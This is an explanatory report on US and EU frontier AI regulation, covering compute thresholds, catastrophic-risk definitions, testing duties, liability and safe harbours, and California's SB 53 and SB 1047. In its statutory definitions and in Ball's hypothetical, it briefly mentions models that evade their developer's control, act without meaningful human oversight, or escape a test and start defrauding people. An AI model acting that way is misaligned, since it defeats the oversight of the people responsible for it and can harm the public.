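# Where AI regulators and developers disagree: risk thresholds, testing before release, and liability

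## The three disputes and the terms they use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A handful of companies build these models, at great expense, and the same model may write software, explain a blood test or help a criminal break into a computer network. Since 2023, governments and these companies have argued about what the law should require of developers. The first dispute is about which models, and how much risk, should trigger legal duties. The second is about what testing a developer must do before releasing a model, and who may stop the release if the results are bad. The third is about who pays when a model causes harm.

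The answers to the three questions depend on one another. If victims can easily sue a developer, a legislature has less need for an official to approve each model before release. A developer that must submit to tests will usually ask for something in return, often protection in court. Bills on frontier AI therefore tend to be bargains that cover all three questions.

### Who takes part

Lawmakers in the European Union, the US Congress and state legislatures, especially those of California, New York and Illinois, write the legal duties. Agencies fill in the detail and do some of the testing. In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Attorneys general, the chief law officers of the states and the federal government, take companies to court for breaking the statutes. Under SB 53, California's September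 2025 law on frontier models, only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. Judges and juries hear claims from people who have been harmed, and much American liability law comes from their decisions.

The same rule can affect companies differently. Large closed-model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) on servers they control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model. Open-weight developers such as China's DeepSeek publish the weights for anyone to download. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that these developers often have no way to monitor use, and that a malicious downloader can frequently remove the safeguards with very little computing. A duty to monitor users would therefore be nearly impossible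 for open-weight developers to meet, while closed developers could meet it at an ongoing expense.

Start-ups worry instead that the threshold will eventually apply to them. Ball observes that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover a far broader range of models, including those of firms too small to handle the paperwork. Investors in such firms share this worry, and they also stand to lose money if a court awards large damages against a company they partly own.

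Developers disagree among themselves, as do regulators, and both change their positions. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would shield developers from many claims over catastrophic harm, while Anthropic was backing a rival bill that would make them liable for such harm, and also where a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed one frontier AI bill by State Senator Scott Wiener in September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, a year later. President Trump's administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws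 in court. The administration then briefly explored government review of models before release, CSIS recounts, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

### Three kinds of threshold

Any rule for frontier models needs a line that separates the models it covers from the rest, or acceptable releases from unacceptable ones. People in this debate use "threshold" for three different lines, which causes much confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard account of the difference.

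A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (operations on decimal numbers). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. SB 53's threshold is 10^26, ten times as high. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists ways to make a model more capable without extra compute, such as better data and new architectures. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

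A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model can give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, the developer must add protections or withhold the model until they are in place. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this type, called safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to develop or release a model. Ability is a better proxy for danger than compute, but it is imperfect because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared.

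A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. In aviation, US regulators hold that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would average about one such failure every twenty years. In an AI example from Koessler and colleagues, the threshold would cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage.

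In principle, a limit on the probability of harm is the best kind of threshold because it measures what people care about. But nobody can yet estimate that probability for AI with much reliability, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended deciding how much risk is tolerable, working out roughly what level of ability would exceed it, and basing release decisions on tests of ability. They also argued that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the tolerable level, and much of the dispute is about that point.

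The expert group that Newsom convened after his 2024 veto still called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised lawmakers to keep a way to change the threshold values over time and to replace the metric if it stops working.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

US bills on frontier AI mostly aim at very large disasters, and SB 53 has supplied the wording for them. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. Catastrophic risk there means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people; the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from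 a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

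The legislature also wrote exceptions into the definition. It excludes risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the public source, but not a rival's chatbot. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A separate clause excludes loss of equity value, so a cyberattack that only reduced a company's market value by a billion dollars would not qualify.

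The definition is narrow in ways that matter for later disputes. The death of one teenager after months of conversation with a chatbot falls far below it, and so do ten thousand small frauds in separate incidents. A risk threshold has to cover both severity and probability, but the definition puts numbers only on severity. For probability, it relies on the phrase "foreseeable and material". SB 53 leaves large developers to define and publish the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk.

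Other legislatures have borrowed the formula. CSIS traces an earlier figure of 100 deaths through the state bills. SB 53's final text cut it to 50, and New York, Illinois and a pending Massachusetts bill followed. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, repeats the California definition almost word for word, including its exclusions. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in committee.

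The federal bill does change the clause on weapons. It replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has escaped control, which generally excludes attacks by a human hacker who directs the model step by step. The federal bill could cover such an attack if the model helped build the hacker's cyber weapon.

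European law covers a broader range of harm. According to CSIS, a "serious incident" under the EU's rules includes the death of or serious harm to even one person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

### The vocabulary of liability

A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone, for which the victim can sue. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law and varies by state. Ball calls it America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI development because it already applies to at least some harms without a special statute.

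Negligence is liability for carelessness. A victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. California's general rule, as restated in an analysis by the California Legislature, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A bill that imposes a duty of care on AI developers writes this sort of obligation into statute, requiring them to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

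Under strict liability, a developer can owe damages even if it took every known precaution against the harm. In a negligence case, the victims have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one skipped. If a model helped someone poison a town's water supply, for example, that precaution might be testing the model's knowledge of toxins.

Product liability is the law under which people sue the makers and sellers of defective products. Ball recounts that American courts began to apply strict liability to products in the mid-twentieth century, when cars, drugs and other mass-produced goods were injuring people who found negligence very hard to prove.

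A safe harbour shields a company from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. One example is SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which OpenAI backed. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. Because recklessness is more serious than negligence, a developer that was only negligent would still be protected if it met the other conditions.

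Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state statutes and discusses the three-year clause alongside new federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and independent verification. Companies that dislike complying with many different state laws favour preemption. Critics fear that Congress will remove state protections without adequately replacing them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* describes the preemption language in the July bill as controversial. Because tort law is mostly state law, a broad enough preemption clause could eliminate victims' claims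 as well as state regulators' rules.

### How liability and testing trade against each other

Under prior approval, an official reviews the evidence before release and either allows the release or stops it. Liability applies after harm occurs, but a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to test carefully and hold back a dangerous model, even with no official involved. An insurer that would have to pay the claim may add to this pressure by requiring particular tests or charging more to developers that skip them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the reach of such private regulation depends on liability law, because insurers have a reason to police only the harms for which their customers are liable.

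Liability cannot completely replace approval. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favours a large role for tort law but concedes that a remedy after the event cannot prevent every harm and needs regulation beside it. This limitation is most serious for the disasters in SB 53's definition, because a court award does little for people who have been killed.

Ball has the opposite objection. He accepts that developers should be liable for their own accidents, such as a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, but he thinks it is a mistake to make them liable in tort for what their customers do. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will be a similar platform, with so many uses that almost any misuse could count as foreseeable. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a model may write the fraudster's words where a telephone company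 only carries them, and the developer of a closed model can refuse to help. His proposed remedy has still been influential. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over customer misuse.

The second link between the disputes is the use of a passed test as a defence in court. California came close to adopting this defence. Successive digests of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version gave a developer with a certified model a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. The digest of the version that Newsom signed in September 2026 does not include this presumption. Senator McNerney's office describes the signed law as a voluntary framework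 for independent organisations that assess AI systems.

Other drafts offer legal protection on different terms. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer with a comparable safety protocol could qualify for the safe harbour by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill doesn't require the models to achieve a particular result. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and would give the verifiers immunity from suit except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. SB 53 offers no legal protection in return for compliance. Its duties add to existing law and leave victims' remedies unchanged.

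By the autumn of 2026 the bargaining had reached the US Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report of a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat also circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

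## Which models the rules cover, 2023–2026

Compute thresholds entered American rules in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the order applied to any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company had to notify the government, explain how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California wrote the same threshold into SB 53 that September, and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act used it again in July 2026.

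A developer whose model exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the developer may contest. The Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list other factors it may consider, including energy use, benchmark scores and whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use the model. California's definition, by contrast, depends on the compute threshold alone, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model there, regardless of its capabilities.

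### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result once. Working out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more.

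Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the same figure. Llama's training compute is therefore nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

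Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, they would have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, about a third as much. The gap is unsurprising because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. An outsider who knows only the number of chips has to guess what fraction of full speed they achieved.

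For many closed models, outsiders don't know the chips or tokens used in training, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Developers have much better records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on self-reported figures, so regulators mostly have to take the developer's word.

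Lawmakers must also decide which computing operations count toward a threshold. Training begins with a long stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, followed by shorter fine-tuning stages that refine its behaviour. A recital in the EU Act would count everything done to improve the model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pretraining alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more computation and other firms often fine-tune the same model again.

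That advice is now outdated. By July 2025, industry observers were putting the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They also ask whether a failed run that restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release. Legislators can answer these questions, but two states may answer them differently, so that the same model counts as a frontier model in only one of them.

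### What a compute threshold misses

In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but misjudged the thresholds' purpose. Developments since then, mostly in reasoning models, have supported her position more than theirs.

OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to train the model to work through a problem before answering, and the model did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. The computing used while a model works on an answer is called inference compute, and training totals don't include it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks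 o1-mini's training compute was probably below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length and samples many answers. The second model would fall well below both thresholds. None of the threshold regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on inference.

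Reasoning also changed what the leading companies built. Transformer, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's rough figure for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, GPT-5's pretraining stayed under the American threshold, though the usual error in such estimates could easily put it over.

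Gains in training efficiency also weaken a fixed compute threshold, but more slowly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that the efficiency of training algorithms has often doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, a model trained today with compute just under the threshold would be about as capable as one trained 16 months ago with twice the threshold amount. The law would not cover the newer model but would still cover older, less efficient models that had used more compute.

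Developers can also avoid the thresholds deliberately. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, drawn from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier-level model without crossing a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or use an unusually large amount of computing for inference. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs, raises a similar difficulty because most of the computing went into the stronger model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies might stop just short of 10^26 operations or structure their business to keep revenue under SB 53's limit.

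Heim and Koessler argue that developers have a reason not to stay below a compute threshold just to avoid the rules, because using less compute generally makes a model weaker. This argument is less convincing now that reasoning models offer another way to reach the same ability. It still has some force for the largest models, where Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies competing at that scale would lose a lot of ability by staying below the threshold, and would avoid only some compliance work.

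The main argument for compute thresholds is practical. Developers know how much compute a model will use early on, cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design, and it rises with cost, so a threshold exempts most small firms. Developers can't test a model's abilities until it exists, and they don't know how many users it will have until after release. Heim and Koessler therefore defended compute as a first filter, which would also make companies spend money on understanding the risks. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

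This arrangement works well when the filter catches too many models, since a developer whose model is caught by mistake only does some extra testing. It doesn't help with small, capable models, which never reach the evaluations.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They argue that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models do, and that legislators can follow a spending total more easily than a training method.

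They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. They compare AI to banking, where a product's risk depends on how the whole firm behaves from day to day, and American law largely regulates the firm. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

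Three weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had advised California against general company-level thresholds. They warned that these could miss a small company with a very influential model, such as DeepSeek, and that a test based on company size could cover huge firms from other industries that were only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger mostly avoids covering those firms because it counts only AI research spending, but it would still miss a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A compute test may miss that developer too. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, for example, includes none from DeepSeek.

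According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model.

### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. They come from a dozen developers, including the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) are estimated above 10^26. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's later key figures is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

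Forecasts suggest that each threshold will come to cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

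A regulator with a few dozen specialists can't give 300 models close attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Act allows updates but contains no formula for them.

### The coverage tests compared

The American proposals of 2026 deal with the growing numbers by adding a test of the company to the test of the model.

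| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company test | Changing the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 (presumption) | None for the presumption | Updates allowed, with no set formula |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | State technology department recommends changes yearly; legislature decides |
| FRONTIER Act, US House bill, July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending. Both over 36 months | Regulator may raise them but not lower them; review at least every two years |
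| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the federal tiers require every developer above 10^26 to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, and very large ones need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The revenue and spending of affiliates count, so a company can't drop a tier by moving its research into a subsidiary.

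Small differences in the wording of these tests can change which developers they cover. Anthropic (2026) would fully cover a laboratory that has trained a model above 10^26, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and sells nothing, because its proposal joins revenue and spending with "or". The FRONTIER Act joins them with "and", so the laboratory would stay in the lowest tier. It would also avoid the heavier duties under SB 53. A firm with $400 million of yearly AI spending and $20 million of yearly revenue would, over three years, meet both federal tests for a large developer, but Anthropic's proposal would not cover it.

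Reason Foundation describes a version of New York's RAISE Act, since amended, that defined covered models by training cost as well as compute. It included some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. A cost test can catch models that a compute test misses, but each new definition adds to the patchwork that companies complain about.

The federal bill would replace much of that patchwork if it passes. It was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, a House Democrat was still pressing for a committee session to amend it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

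### Capability-based rules and open weights

OpenAI wants a developer's duties to depend on how capable its systems are. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called in September for "mandatory, capability-based" federal regulation. It would apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and not to start-ups and researchers far from the frontier.

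Ability is a better guide to danger than compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability is what brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Abilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the risks may first appear. Lawmakers could get around this by using compute or spending to determine which developers must test, and basing any further requirements on the results. Lehane's reference to well-resourced laboratories is compatible with that approach, but his post doesn't specify a test or a level of ability.

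It also leaves open whether "frontier" means a fixed level of danger or closeness to the most capable models. The distinction matters to open-weight developers. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response, and that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". In the same post, he expects open models to approach today's frontier. A threshold fixed at today's dangerous abilities would then cover them, but one that rose with the most capable models might never do so.

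Open-weight developers also have reason to worry about compute thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the EU threshold in 2024, and if Epoch AI's forecast is roughly right, many models well behind the leading ones will pass 10^26 operations by 2030. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which can require a new public report.

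It is also unclear whether a firm that adapts an open model becomes a frontier developer under the bill. The bill's compute total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model must count the original training compute as its own, or that only a company that used that much compute itself qualifies. The revenue and spending tests wouldn't resolve this, because they don't apply to the lowest tier.

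### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act lets a new Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. Anthropic, by contrast, warns that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may then make sense.

Heim and Koessler had argued that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. They considered evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless, and the arrival of many smaller developers above the threshold, to be reasons to raise it. The House bill requires the official to choose the levels that best capture models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. The official could therefore conclude that 10^26 had become too high but have no power to lower it.

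If efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about four and a half years. Progress in reasoning could shorten that considerably. Even the largest companies would benefit from the gap, because the bill requires their safety frameworks to cover only their frontier models. A smaller but dangerous model could fall outside the framework.

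There is a decent case for the restriction. An agency that can lower its own threshold can extend its own reach, and the lowest tier has no revenue or spending test to protect a university or a start-up. Congress could lower the threshold itself, but it is slow. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

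Congress could meet most of the objection by letting the official lower the compute line only for companies that already pass the revenue and spending tests. Small developers would still know that they are exempt, and the rules would cover capable small models from the biggest companies. The rules would still not cover a cheap, dangerous model from a small company, and neither would Anthropic's proposal until someone adds the capability threshold.

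## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that addressed all three disputes. It set out which models it covered, what their developers had to do before release, and what a careless developer might have to pay. Wiener had already tried this combination in an outline bill, SB 294. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that bill combined rigorous safety testing with "strong liability" for foreseeable damage.

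Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Senate had passed it 32 to 1 by June. Opposition grew over the summer, and the Senate passed the amended version 29 to 9 at the end of August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

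### What the bill required

The final text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on the bill's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the compute threshold was roughly ten times the level of any existing model.

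From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute figures every year. Only the legislature could change the dollar figures, apart from adjustments for inflation. This mattered because computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million one year and prices then halved, a developer could use twice as many operations and still not be covered by the law. In a coalition letter opposing the bill, the International Center for Law and Economics (2024) complained that one company might face permanent duties while a competitor that trained a model six months later faced none.

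The first duties applied before training began. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. These early duties make sense if, before release, someone could steal a model or the model could do damage on its own.

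The bill required a shutdown to halt training and turn off every copy of the model under the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, although many open-source developers had feared a compulsory kill switch. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to switch off the machines those customers were using.

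Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. The developer made this judgment without needing an official's approval, but the attorney general could later disagree.

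Critical harm covered four kinds of disaster:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
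- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm was broader than the corresponding definition California adopted a year later in SB 53. Its threshold for monetary damage was half as high, it included a catch-all for other harms, and it could cover a cyberattack that a human hacker directed step by step.

The bill would also have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign a compliance statement each year. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a failure of the controls that kept people from modifying the model.

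For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30 percent. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages. The closest the bill came to letting an outsider block a release was allowing the attorney general to ask a judge to order a developer to stop, even if no harm had occurred.

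A court would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by considering the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with those of similar developers. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers, and would not have changed victims' existing rights to sue.

### The opponents' letters

Meta criticized the bill in June. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told Wiener that it created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Both complaints had merit. The bill required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that later became CAISI, but the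 institute was still writing its guidance.

The Assembly committee had itself provided some evidence for Meta's position on open models. The June draft held the original developer responsible for the safety of copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that would bring a model under the bill. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had retrained it that much. The August amendments somewhat narrowed developers' responsibility. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that a developer would be responsible for a modified model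 only if the original had materially helped the wrongdoer.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment, weaken American leadership in technology and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Few start-ups could spend $100 million on one training run, so the direct burden on them was small, but an indirect burden was more plausible. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that many start-ups build on open models because they can't afford to train their own, and that critics thought liability might discourage Meta from releasing more of them. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down.

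Google also opposed the bill, over fears for innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent lawmakers long letters but wrote little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

OpenAI came out against the bill only on 21 August, after the main amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are national security matters that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle. OpenAI (2024) warned that if states competed for the few people who understand these risks, they would spread that expertise thin. Kwon thought states could write narrower laws, on deepfakes or bias in hiring. He also predicted that the bill would drive engineers and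 entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was nearly true, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general and the proposed Board of Frontier Models but objected to a state being in charge of them, not to their content. Wiener called the claim that companies would leave a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). He didn't address Lofgren's second worry, that companies might keep models out of the state, though few would willingly give up so large a market.

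OpenAI's strongest argument against SB 1047 was that one federal law would be better than fifty state laws. But Congress had not passed such a law, and under the bill's final text, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

### Anthropic's case against penalties before harm

Anthropic made the most detailed criticism, and its first letter shaped the August amendments. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it heavily. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement". The bill as then written would have let the state seek large penalties from a developer whose protocol or tests fell short of a legal standard, even if nobody had been hurt.

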